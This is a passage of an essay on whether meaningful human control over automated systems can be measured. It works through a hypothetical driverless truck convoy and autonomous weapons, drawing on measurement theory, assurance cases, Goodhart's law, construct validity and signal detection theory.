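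Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Investigators accept an imperfect standard for the time being, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. For the convoy, this would mean adopting the rule now and relying on inspectors' crude judgements of who is in control. Researchers would use those judgements to pick the first promising metrics, which might later show where the inspectors had been wrong.

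Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use a thermometer to explain the tracking condition. They say a system tracks people's reasons as a mercury column follows the temperature in a room and does not respond to the humidity. In the convoy, the trucks correspond to the mercury and the driver's reasons to the temperature. To check how well the trucks follow those reasons, an inspector needs an independent way to measure the reasons. Regnault's predecessors likewise needed an independent measure of temperature, but they had none.

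Whether human control offers as good a starting point as sensation is partly an empirical question, which the company could investigate with a small study. It could show twenty inspectors pairs of recorded runs and ask them, separately, in which run the driver had more control. If they mostly agreed, their judgements could serve as a starting point for measurement, as sensation did for the thermoscope. If they agreed only in obvious cases, such as when one driver was asleep, their judgements would be a much weaker starting point.

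I would not expect the parallel to hold all the way.

 

People feel heat directly, but an inspector sees only behaviour and has to infer what the driver understood. An inspector who knows how the run ended may also give a lucky driver too much credit, although the company could prevent this by stopping the recordings before the outcome. Control has several components, such as information and time, and a driver can have more of one and less of another, so whether a single scale could rank such cases is a separate problem. Drivers and manufacturers also have good reason to learn what the inspectors reward and change their behaviour to match, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring the temperature of water.

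The thermometer also took a long time to develop, with more than two centuries between the first thermoscopes and Regnault's work. During that time, nobody used the early readings to decide whether to revoke a licence. Chang's account justifies learning from an imperfect measure, but it gives much less support to fining a company on the basis of one.

### Requirements written without metrics

Several writers have already drafted requirements for human control that contain no metrics. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five patterns of control and name the mental state that each one requires:

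- One person controls the machine in real time, and needs an accurate understanding of its surroundings and activity, including what is ethically and legally at stake.
- A team controls it in real time, as with the Reaper drone. Each member may know only part of the situation, but together they must have the whole picture.
- A person gives precise instructions beforehand, and must be able to anticipate the situations that the machine will meet.
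- A person gives the machine only a goal, and must also understand how it turns goals into actions.
- People and machines work as a team, and the people need justified trust in the machines. Van Diggelen and colleagues think that this is not yet feasible.

Their example of control by prior instruction is a drone that photographs a village along a route chosen to avoid sacred buildings. If the village is as the operator imagined it, she has controlled the drone even though she did not intervene during the flight. If the drone meets a funeral procession she did not foresee, she may have lost control, even if it follows her instructions perfectly.

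The haulage company could use these patterns to split up its rule. The driver controls the convoy's route and speed in real time. She cannot control the second truck's emergency braking in real time, because the gap between the trucks is too short for a human to react. The engineers who set the gap control that braking beforehand, so they, rather than the driver, must anticipate wet roads and worn tyres. An inspector can check whether the company has assigned every function to somebody.

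The patterns don't specify how much awareness the driver or the engineers need. Van Diggelen and colleagues have written requirements first, but they regard them as unfinished and conclude that meaningful human control can serve its moral purpose only once people define it by specific and measurable criteria.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) focuses more on the organisation around the operator. He derives nine principles from earlier work in defence, driving and healthcare. Besides tracking and tracing, they include clear roles for people and machines, broad stakeholder involvement, backup safeguards, and continual improvement through training, experience and redesign.

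His framework arranges the people who influence a machine by how close they are to its operation. The user and the technology are at the centre, with a remote supervisor at the edge of that inner group. Designers, trainers and the surrounding environment come next, followed by government, regulators and society. For each person or organisation, the company would record what they can change and how they learn that a change is needed. For example, if drivers keep reporting that the convoy brakes too late in fog, someone at the manufacturer must receive the reports and be able to change the software.

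An auditor could verify such a chain from documents and interviews. Calvert admits that the tracking condition is harder to capture, because somebody has to define the relevant human reasons and validate them for each system. A company could therefore draw a complete diagram of who is responsible for a convoy even if the convoy does not respond to what its driver is trying to do.

### The four properties in the convoy

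Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that can be turned into checks more directly. They consider each property necessary for meaningful human control, but they do not consider the four together sufficient. A system can satisfy each property to a greater or lesser degree, and they leave the choice of metrics to each system's designers.

One property is an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car engineers already specify the conditions in which an automated vehicle can operate, such as types of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which it ought to operate. For instance, the convoy may be able to keep its short gaps beside a motorway exit, but it ought not to if that stops other drivers from reaching the exit.

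The inspector can check today whether the company has written down such a domain, and can ask the company to show that the software opens the gaps at an exit and does not form a convoy in snow. But this cannot establish that the document covers every morally important situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundaries to remain blurred, partly because people disagree about them, and want people to be able to decide when the system should depart from those boundaries.

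The inspector can already check much of another property, explicit links between the machine's actions and human decisions. The inspector could pick a moment from last night's run, such as when the gap between the second and third trucks shrank at 2:14, and ask the company to trace the change to the people who chose that setting. If the records don't identify them, the link is missing. The property also requires that people who make such decisions know at the time that they are morally responsible for them. A signed briefing is some evidence of this, but people sometimes sign things they haven't understood.

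The driver and the software must also have *compatible representations* of the situation. A dangerous mismatch arises if the driver believes the software is steering while the software treats her as the one in charge. On a closed track, the inspector could switch off a radar or hand back the steering, stop the trial, and ask the driver what each truck is doing. Comparing her answers with the log would reveal gross mismatches. The inspector could also examine the sensors to see whether the software can detect that she has left her seat. These checks are worth making, but they reveal little about what she understands, unprompted, in the ninth hour of a real shift.

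The remaining property concerns ability, authority and responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the principle that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and that her authority should not exceed her ability:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Responsibility, authority and ability have no common unit, so the inspector can treat them as lists. Everything the driver answers for should correspond to something she is allowed to do, and everything she is allowed to do should be something she can do in time. If the company holds her responsible for safe gaps in fog but lets only the dispatcher widen them, the convoy fails the test, and the inspector can see this from the job description alone.

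Ability is the hardest of the three to check. The company can establish by inspection that the pedal is within reach, and by analysis whether the shortest warning leaves enough time for a given reaction. But it would need something like the trial with sixty drivers to find out whether drivers notice the warning, understand it and act on it.

These checks are therefore better at showing that control is missing than at confirming that it is present. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a system completely lacking any one of the properties is not under meaningful human control. An inspector who finds no written domain, or no record of who set the gaps, could keep the convoy off the road tonight without measuring anything. If all four properties are present to some degree, the inspector still has to decide whether the driver has enough of each, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give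 no general threshold.

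## The case that no single number can capture human control

Some lawyers, philosophers and engineers reject any attempt to measure human control with a single score. They think that whether control is meaningful is a moral and legal judgement about a particular situation, and that a universal score would be arbitrary. On their view, it would be a mistake to decide whether the convoy's driver has enough control by scoring the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, adding up the scores and setting a pass mark.

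Suppose the inspector rates only two things, each out of 100: how well informed the driver is and how much time she has. One convoy gets 90 for information and 50 for time, and a rival gets 60 and 80. With equal weights, both score 70. The first convoy wins by 74 to 68 if information counts for 60 percent of the total, but the rival wins by 72 to 66 if time does. Choosing the weights that best predict accidents would make the total a measure of safety rather than control.

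### Three roles for people

Amoroso and Tamburrini develop this position for autonomous weapons. They derive the control people *ought* to keep from the laws of war, international criminal law and the idea of human dignity. These sources give people three roles, and control is meaningful only if people always fill all three.

A *fail-safe actor* prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage. Amoroso and Tamburrini think a person has to do this because machines make different mistakes from people. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon could therefore make fewer errors than soldiers and still make a disastrous one that any soldier would have avoided, and an average error rate would not show this risk.

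An *accountability attractor* is someone a court can justly convict when a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. Conviction requires intent or knowledge, so what the commander could foresee matters. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in those situations without the order. On a crowded battlefield, she often can't tell whether the situation is similar to the one she planned for. She and the weapon's programmers could then argue in court that nobody could have predicted the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't accept compensation from the state as a substitute for conviction, because criminal law exists to condemn and punish the individuals who did wrong.

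A *moral agency enactor* ensures that a person, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, even when the target is an enemy soldier who can lawfully be attacked. The argument comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks that when a machine launches an attack, in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die. If he is right, even a weapon that never hit the wrong target would lack that decision.

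Because people must fill all three roles, strength in one can't make up for the absence of another, which rules out averaging the three scores. The lowest score could be used instead, but this requires a common scale for comparing the severity of a shortfall in accountability with that of a shortfall in fail-safe protection, and the three arguments don't provide one.

### Why one level of control does not suit all weapons

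Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject proposals that would require the same form of control for every weapon. The Dutch government considered it enough for commanders to exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini find this too permissive for a weapon such as the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars, because the enemy may move a radar next to a school after the launch. A ban on all autonomy would be too strict, because it would cover defences such as Iron Dome, whose use against incoming rockets hardly anyone considers unlawful. Giving a human supervisor a veto, as a compromise, may also be inadequate, because some weapons may become too fast to veto and people are especially prone to trust a machine too much when they can only override it.

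Their alternative is a set of conditional rules. Each rule describes what a weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and then assigns one of five levels of control, which they adapt from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
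4. A program selects and attacks the target, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program does both without further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would apply by default, and states could agree on exceptions. Level 3 might be acceptable for weapons that target people in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas. Level 4 might be acceptable only for defensive weapons that attack objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control, unless the limits on time and space are so tight that each targeting decision is reliably traceable to a person.

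The five levels are a scale, so Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a universal threshold but not every kind of metric. But the scale ranks how people and machines divide the work and doesn't measure how well the people do their part. An operator at level 3 who approves every target within a second has only nominal control. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to prevent this by requiring understandable information, explanations of the machine's choices, and training, but they don't say how much of each is enough.

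Applying the scale also takes judgement. Some missiles, fired together, divide a group of targets, such as a line of tanks, among themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini put these missiles at level 1 if the person who fired them had already picked out that specific group, even though dividing up the targets looks like level 5. Their rules also contain vague terms. They criticise Sparrow for defining autonomous weapons as "sufficiently complex" without a measure of complexity, yet their own sample rule applies in a "sufficiently structured" scenario. Governments could disagree about whether a busy strait qualifies, much as they now disagree about "meaningful".

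The haulage company could write conditional rules too. On a dry motorway with no exit for five kilometres, the software might close the gaps between trucks while the driver supervises. In rain, it would need her approval first. At roadworks, the convoy would split up and she would drive the front truck herself. An inspector could check whether the company followed these rules without scoring anyone's control, but someone would still have to justify the five-kilometre threshold.

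### Evidence from the whole life of a system

At the Berlin workshop, Laura Humphrey of the US Air Force Research Laboratory said she does not believe in numbers for trust. She wanted evidence, throughout a system's life cycle, about how people build it, why they designed it that way and what they assumed. Trust differs from control, since a driver can trust a convoy she has no power to influence, but Humphrey's objection applies to both. If 58 of 60 drivers respond correctly on the test track, the inspector still doesn't know why the engineers chose one alarm tone for three different events. The result also doesn't cover a software update that the company installs a month later.

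NATO's research group on meaningful human control, HFM-330, also considers the whole life cycle. Its final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), distinguishes control in real time from control beforehand, control by one person from control by several, and direct from indirect control. Those distinctions allow eight combinations, and a metric that suits one may make no sense for another. Braking time might be informative about a driver who controls the convoy directly and in real time, but not about the engineers who set the gaps between the trucks six months earlier.

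According to Nordic Defence Sector, the group sees meaningful human control as part of a complex system of people, organisations and technology, rather than as a simple attribute. It says this requires action at different phases of an AI system's life, and it sees no universal solution. Its "holistic bowtie model" is meant to show how methods of control at different levels affect each other. GovCon Exec explains that the model links human-machine systems to organisations and societies, and these to larger systems such as Earth and space. For the convoy, a clearer display belongs to the level of driver and truck, a rest schedule to the company, and a special driving licence to society, but even the best display will help little if the schedule leaves the driver exhausted.

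The group's 17 methods include metrics for situational awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. It is therefore possible to reject the idea that human control is a single attribute and still measure some of its parts. The number of methods does not indicate how many a particular system needs or how good the results must be.

That choice depends partly on why a person is there. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, which builds on the group's work, lists performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments among the usual reasons. If the haulage company keeps a driver so that deliveries continue when the software fails, it needs evidence that she can still drive a truck competently after weeks of supervising. If it keeps her to refuse unlawful instructions, it needs evidence that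 she can recognise one and won't lose her job for refusing.

### An assurance argument for the convoy

Humphrey's kinds of evidence need some structure before an inspector can use them. An *assurance argument* provides it by setting out a claim, the evidence that supports it and the assumptions on which it depends. Companies in the nuclear, rail and defence industries already write such arguments about safety, and usually call them safety cases. Part of one for the convoy might look like this:

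- **Claim:** after a single radar failure on a motorway, at up to 80 kilometres per hour, a trained driver can identify the affected truck and bring the convoy to a safe state.
- **Evidence:** an inspection of the brake wiring, a calculation of how long the gaps stay safe, the trial with sixty drivers, training records, and reports of near misses since the latest software update.
- **Assumptions:** radars fail one at a time, the driver is no more tired than the drivers in the trial, and the display shows a failure within half a second.

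The argument still includes the trial, but as one of several pieces of evidence, and a critic can now challenge each part separately. For example, wet snow might cover the radars on all three trucks within a minute, so that they fail almost together. This objection would not have changed the trial score of 58 out of 60, but the company would now have to keep the convoy off snowy roads or produce evidence about multiple failures.

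No formula determines when the evidence is sufficient, so a reviewer has to decide. Whoever writes the argument usually wants approval and may look mainly for evidence in favour. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. An assurance argument for the convoy would need reviewers who are independent of the manufacturer and have time to look for what is missing.

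### A moral hazard analysis

The panel in Berlin also proposed a *moral hazard analysis*. Safety engineers routinely carry out hazard analyses, in which they list what could go wrong with a system, what might cause it and what would prevent it. A moral version would apply the same procedure to wrongs such as unfair blame as well as to injuries. (Economists use "moral hazard" for something else, the tendency to take more risks when other people bear the cost.) Here is what a few entries for the convoy might look like:

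| What could go wrong | How it could happen | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The driver takes the blame for a collision she could not have prevented. | The second truck brakes too late, and hers is the only name in the records. | The company records who approved the gap setting and for which conditions. |
| The driver keeps the convoy together although she thinks it is unsafe. | Splitting the convoy uses more fuel, and she gets a bonus for saving fuel. | The company pays no fuel bonus for convoy runs. |
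| The trucks fail to make room for a motorcyclist who has slipped between them. | The engineers trained the software on recordings with few motorcycles. | The engineers test the convoy with motorcycles and widen the gaps in heavy traffic. |
| A dispatcher who cannot see the road overrules the driver. | The software gives the dispatcher's commands priority. | The driver's command to slow down or split the convoy always prevails. |

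The company could act on every row without knowing how much control the driver has overall. If it couldn't afford all the safeguards, it would again need a common measure to choose between them. Engineers often rank physical hazards by severity and likelihood, but there is no obvious unit for comparing unfair blame with a motorcyclist's broken leg. The list will also contain only the wrongs that somebody in the room thought of. Drivers are more likely than engineers to bring up the fuel bonus, so the company would have to invite them.

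### When a measure becomes a target

A metric can also lose its validity because people rely on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now use *Goodhart's law* to mean that any measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. A metric of human control that worked well in research could therefore work badly after a regulator adopts it.

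Federal rules generally allow American truck drivers to drive for eleven hours after ten hours off duty. Hours are a rough measure of fatigue, and drivers could easily understate them in paper logs. From December 2017, most drivers who had to keep these logs needed an electronic device that records driving time automatically. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared smaller haulage firms with the largest ones, many of which already used the devices. Violations of the hours rules fell, but accidents did not. Drivers at small firms also committed more unsafe driving violations, such as speeding. A plausible explanation is that drivers who could no longer exceed the hours limit tried to cover the same distance in less time.

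More accurate records of driving hours seem to have encouraged risks that the devices were not meant to police, which could have happened without anyone falsifying the new logs. The evidence is limited because serious accidents are rare and the study covers only the early period of the mandate. It shows that a regulator can obtain the number it asked for without the improvement in safety it expected, but not that limits on driving hours are useless.

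If the haulage company's licence depended on 57 correct responses out of 60, the company would train its drivers for the three events in the test. Their scores would probably rise, but they might be no better at understanding a fourth kind of fault. The inspector could reduce this problem by keeping the events secret and choosing them from a large, changing set. But that would make scores harder to compare from year to year, because the new events might be easier.

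Goodhart's law supports assurance arguments less than it may seem to. A company that needs a completed argument to get its licence has a reason to produce a convincing document whether or not the convoy is any good. The Nimrod safety case shows that people can treat an argument as a formality, just as they can train for a test.

### Replies from the defenders of measurement

Opponents of a universal score still need someone to decide whether the convoy passes. Two reviewers may read the same assurance argument and reach opposite verdicts, and then the manufacturer will look for the more lenient one. So even a regulator that relies entirely on judgement, and never scores the drivers, has to measure how consistent its reviewers are. It can do this by giving several of them the same arguments and counting how often they disagree.

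Defenders of metrics can also give up the single number and keep several partial ones. If one convoy warns its drivers two seconds earlier than a rival, and more of them can identify the failed truck, it is better in both respects and nobody has to choose weights. If it warns earlier but fewer drivers understand the warning, the buyer has to decide which difference is more important on its roads. This leaves room for the moral judgement that Amoroso and Tamburrini insist on, and a regulator could still set a separate minimum for each metric. Using several metrics doesn't help with a role that nobody has a metric for, which seems to be true of the moral agency enactor.

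A more modest reply is that a regulator may not need to grade control if it can detect when control is absent. Control has several necessary conditions, so if any one of them fails, control is missing. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about the war in Ukraine, warns of safeguards that keep a human "in the loop" in name only, because there are more targets than any operator can review and attacks happen faster than people can react. An investigator with access to the records could look for both problems.

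The same approach would work for trucks. Suppose a dispatcher has to approve every lane change for 20 convoys, and each convoy makes six requests an hour. She gets 120 requests an hour, an average of 30 seconds for each. If it takes 45 seconds to check the camera pictures properly, she can check at most 80 an hour, and at least 40 don't get a proper check. The inspector needs to know only how long a check takes and how many requests there are, and doesn't have to decide how time and information should count toward a total.

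Passing this check would prove little, because a dispatcher with fifty seconds for each request may still approve all of them without looking, and a company that knows the limit can add just enough staff to meet it. The check may be acceptable as a legal minimum meant to keep the worst systems off the road. But a haulage company choosing between two convoys that both pass could not use it to learn which gives its drivers more control.

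## What would make a metric of human control valid

A haulage company that compares two convoys by a metric of control has to trust that the metric measures control rather than quick reflexes, obedience or luck. An inspector cannot check this just by watching, because she can see what a driver does but not what the driver knows. Psychologists face the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence, and since the 1950s they have developed ways to test measures of things they cannot observe.

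### How psychologists validate a test

Validation is fairly simple when everyone agrees on the result that matters. An employer who wants productive workers can check whether applicants' scores on a wooden-block test predict their later output, without knowing what the test measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case, in which no such criterion is fully adequate. Investigators then have only a *construct*, an attribute they assume people have and reveal in their test results, and a theory that predicts what should and should not vary with it. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores fit those predictions.

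In one of their examples, students' scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two things rise together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no such trend.) The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. But the scores also have a correlation of 0.45 with how tense the students' fraternity brothers think they are, and almost none with the students' vocational aims. This fits a test of anxiety much better than a test of ambition.

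Later theorists disagreed about how much the word "valid" should cover. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, wanted validity to be a single judgement that also includes the social consequences of using the scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

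Suppose a metric accurately measures drivers' control, but companies that have to report it exhaust their drivers with practice sessions. The metric would still be valid under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, but the exhaustion would count against its validity under Messick's approach. Whichever definition a regulator prefers, it needs to know both how accurately the metric measures control and how reporting it affects drivers before writing it into a rule.

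Borsboom and colleagues' definition also raises the question of whether control exists as one attribute, which is easy to overlook in a study of correlations. If "control" is a collective name for information, time and a working brake, a single score can't be valid because there is no single attribute for it to measure, although separate scores for the three could each be valid.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to computing. They argue that many unfair decisions by software come from a mismatch between a construct and the stand-in that programmers measure. For instance, American hospitals used models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and many of these models treated the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, and only 18 percent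 of the patients one model selected were Black. Researchers have since used the framework on other systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), for example, applies it to language models that act as judges.

### The checks applied to the convoy

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Five matter most for human control, and the other two are whether the scores look plausible at first sight and whether they support interesting hypotheses. The closed-track trial, in which sixty drivers each respond to a staged event, is a convenient metric for applying the five.

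A metric has *content validity* if it includes everything that belongs to the construct and nothing that doesn't. This is difficult to achieve when people understand the construct in conflicting ways, as they do with fairness, so Jacobs and Wallach ask designers to state which understanding they have adopted. The haulage company could adopt the Berlin workshop's definition, which mentions informed choices, sufficient time and influence. Under that definition, a log of braking times covers only part of control, and the trial covers more. A lawyer who cares mainly about responsibility might still reject the trial, but she would be disagreeing with the definition, and more precise timing would not resolve that.

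For *convergent validity*, the company compares its metric with other measures of the same thing. It could ask experienced drivers to watch recordings of the trial and rate each colleague's control, and see whether the ratings rise with the scores. Agreement is reassuring only if the other measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Several of them use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so they would probably agree with each other even where the police arrest the wrong people. Two metrics of control could likewise agree because both give higher scores to drivers who touch the controls often.

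The scores should also not depend on things unrelated to control, a property called *discriminant validity*. In the trial, a driver has to explain afterwards what went wrong, and an articulate driver may get credit for more understanding than she has. Cronbach and Meehl show how to put a rough lower limit on such a problem by squaring the correlation between the scores and a measure of the unrelated trait. If the trial scores had a correlation of 0.5 with a vocabulary test, at least 25 percent of the reliable variation between drivers would reflect something other than control.

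Inspectors could also mistake diligence for control. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI system that graded students' work. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An inspector who measured control by the share of cases an overseer had opened would have rated these participants highly.

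*Predictive validity* is a metric's ability to forecast things it doesn't already contain. Drivers who do well in the trial should later do well with a fault that the trial left out, such as a burst tyre on the second truck. Collisions would be a more important outcome to predict, but even a good metric might predict them badly, because they are rare and also depend on the weather and other motorists. If the prediction fails, the company can't tell from that alone whether the metric is wrong or its own theory of what control does is wrong.

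Finally, *consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on the scores. Jacobs and Wallach describe American school districts that judged teachers by changes in their students' test results, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test. The haulage company's trial has the same weakness, which is an instance of Goodhart's law.

All this work takes years, and even psychologists often don't do it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

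### The missing reference case

A breathalyser manufacturer can compare the device's readings with blood samples from the same people. There is no equivalent check for a metric of human control, because people don't agree on how to establish how much control a driver really had on a given trip.

Cronbach and Meehl explain why expert judgement may be no better than the test it is used to check. They imagine a psychologist who suspects that patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and who compares the test with a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist calls him rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is not obviously better evidence of rigidity than counting dots. An inspector who rates a driver highly for sitting upright and watching the display has evidence of about the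 same quality. Someone could check the inspector against a panel of professors, and the professors against something else, but Cronbach and Meehl say this kind of search leads to "infinite frustration".

They also say that people can do without a reference case only if those who use the measure share roughly the same theory of the construct. If one person takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence may convince one that a test is valid and the other that it is not.

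Some writers on human control judge it by what it achieves, and others by what the person can do.

### Outcomes or capacities

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for judging oversight by its outcomes. Its framework, developed from a 2025 Schloss Dagstuhl seminar on human oversight, defines oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and they are effective to the extent that harm becomes less likely and less severe.

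Oversight can achieve this in three increasingly demanding ways. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In *error detection*, the person notices that the system has gone wrong and decides whether to override it. In *synergy*, the person corrects the system's mistakes and keeps its good decisions well enough that the two together do better than either would alone.

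The framework also covers people outside the cab. It distinguishes real-time oversight from *systemic* oversight, in which developers look for patterns over many runs and redesign the system, and from *compliance* oversight, in which officials enforce rules and contracts. A driver who brakes when the software changes lanes at a bad time is exercising real-time oversight, while an engineer who notices forty such lane changes in a month and retrains the software is exercising systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for recording who watches what and who may intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

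The other candidate for a reference is a list of capacities. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also take the reduction of risk as the aim, but they ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including which risks are imminent and what would avert them.
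- **Self-control:** she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out. Someone who is severely short of sleep may lack it, and so may someone whose work is so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions and rejects well-qualified applicants of colour can have the other three and still fail here.

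In their view, the first three together make a person morally responsible, so they sum up their proposal as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions."

Good outcomes often accompany a capacity for control, but they can also occur without it. Suppose the software limits the convoy to 60 kilometres per hour when a sensor detects someone in the driver's seat, and allows 80 when the cab is empty. A wiring fault has disconnected all the driver's controls, and she doesn't know it. Collisions are rarer and milder when she is aboard because the convoy is slower, so her oversight appears to work even though she has no causal power. Her pedal is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, because it only seems to give her influence.

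Gaube and colleagues could reply that this isn't oversight, since the driver can't intervene. That seems right, but the collision figures alone would not have shown that the driver lacked this ability.

The opposite case is more common. An alert, well-trained driver with working controls may spend a year on a convoy that never makes a mistake. She prevents no harm because there is none to prevent. It would still be odd to conclude that she had no control, because control depends partly on what she would have done if a radar had failed.

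Capacities are therefore the better reference for a metric of control, but fitting intentions should be left out. They are part of good oversight rather than control, since a commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack that is then carried out was in control of the weapon. The remaining capacities, which are causal power, epistemic access and self-control, come close to the Berlin definition.

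But a list of capacities does not supply the missing reference case. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague because demands vary by setting, and they don't try to settle how much is enough. Capacities are also hard to observe. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The clinicians were qualified and free to disagree with the software, so they would probably have passed a checklist of capacities. Sterz and colleagues can answer that automation bias weakens epistemic access and self-control, but that weakness was revealed only by the errors.

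Outcomes are therefore still useful evidence about capacities. They are most informative in a trial with planted faults, where the inspector knows what should have happened.

### Two operators with the same intervention rate

The simplest measure in such a trial is how often the dispatcher intervenes. Suppose dispatchers A and B each review 100 lane changes proposed by the convoys' software, 10 of which the inspector has made faulty. A stops 9 faulty lane changes and 1 sound one, while B stops 1 faulty lane change and 9 sound ones. Both have the same intervention rate of 10 percent.

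*Signal detection theory* separates them. Psychologists use it to study how well people distinguish a signal, such as a faint tone, from background noise, and Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI systems as such a task. The theory assumes that each lane change gives the operator a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Faulty lane changes tend to give a stronger impression than sound ones, but some sound ones seem more wrong than some faulty ones. The operator intervenes when the impression exceeds her own threshold.

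Two figures describe the result. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty decisions that she stops, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound decisions that she stops. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups of impressions, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, positive above that and negative below.

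| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions stopped | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Sound decisions stopped | 1 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Intervention rate | 10% | 10% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 10% |
| d′ | 1.28 − (−2.29) ≈ 3.6 | −1.28 − (−1.28) = 0 |

Operator B stops sound and faulty lane changes equally often, so she would do just as well by choosing at random which to stop. Operator A is very good at telling sound lane changes from faulty ones.

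The threshold is separate from the sensitivity. If A became more cautious and stopped nearly every faulty lane change, she would also stop about ten sound ones. Her intervention rate would double to about 20 percent, but she would be no better or worse at telling good decisions from bad.

In a trial with ten known faults, an intervention rate of zero still shows that the operator stopped none of them, and a rate of 2 percent shows that she failed to stop at least eight. Any rate above zero also shows that she sometimes uses the override, which is useful to an inspector who suspects that she approves everything. But the rate can't show whether she stops the right decisions. On the road, where nobody knows the number of faults, a falling rate may mean that the software has improved or that the operator has stopped looking. A company that demanded a rate of 10 percent could easily end up with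 operators like B.

Sensitivity is a much better metric, but it has limits. Ten faults are too few for a precise estimate, since an operator who catches nine of them might catch anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly all over thousands of faults. The formula also gives the same weight to a lane change that would scrape a mirror and one that would kill a motorcyclist. Calculating sensitivity requires knowing which decisions were faulty, which is easy when the inspector planted the faults but much harder when the faults are moral. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that some requirements lack a clear ground truth. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so it is harder for an inspector to plant a decision that everyone would agree is unfair than a lane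 change into an occupied lane.

### Disconnecting the override

A valid metric of human control should at least fall when an operator's control is reduced. An inspector can test this by disconnecting the override or hiding a key piece of information, changing nothing else, and checking whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the metric misses something essential to control. The test doesn't require knowing exactly how much control the operator has, which nobody can establish.

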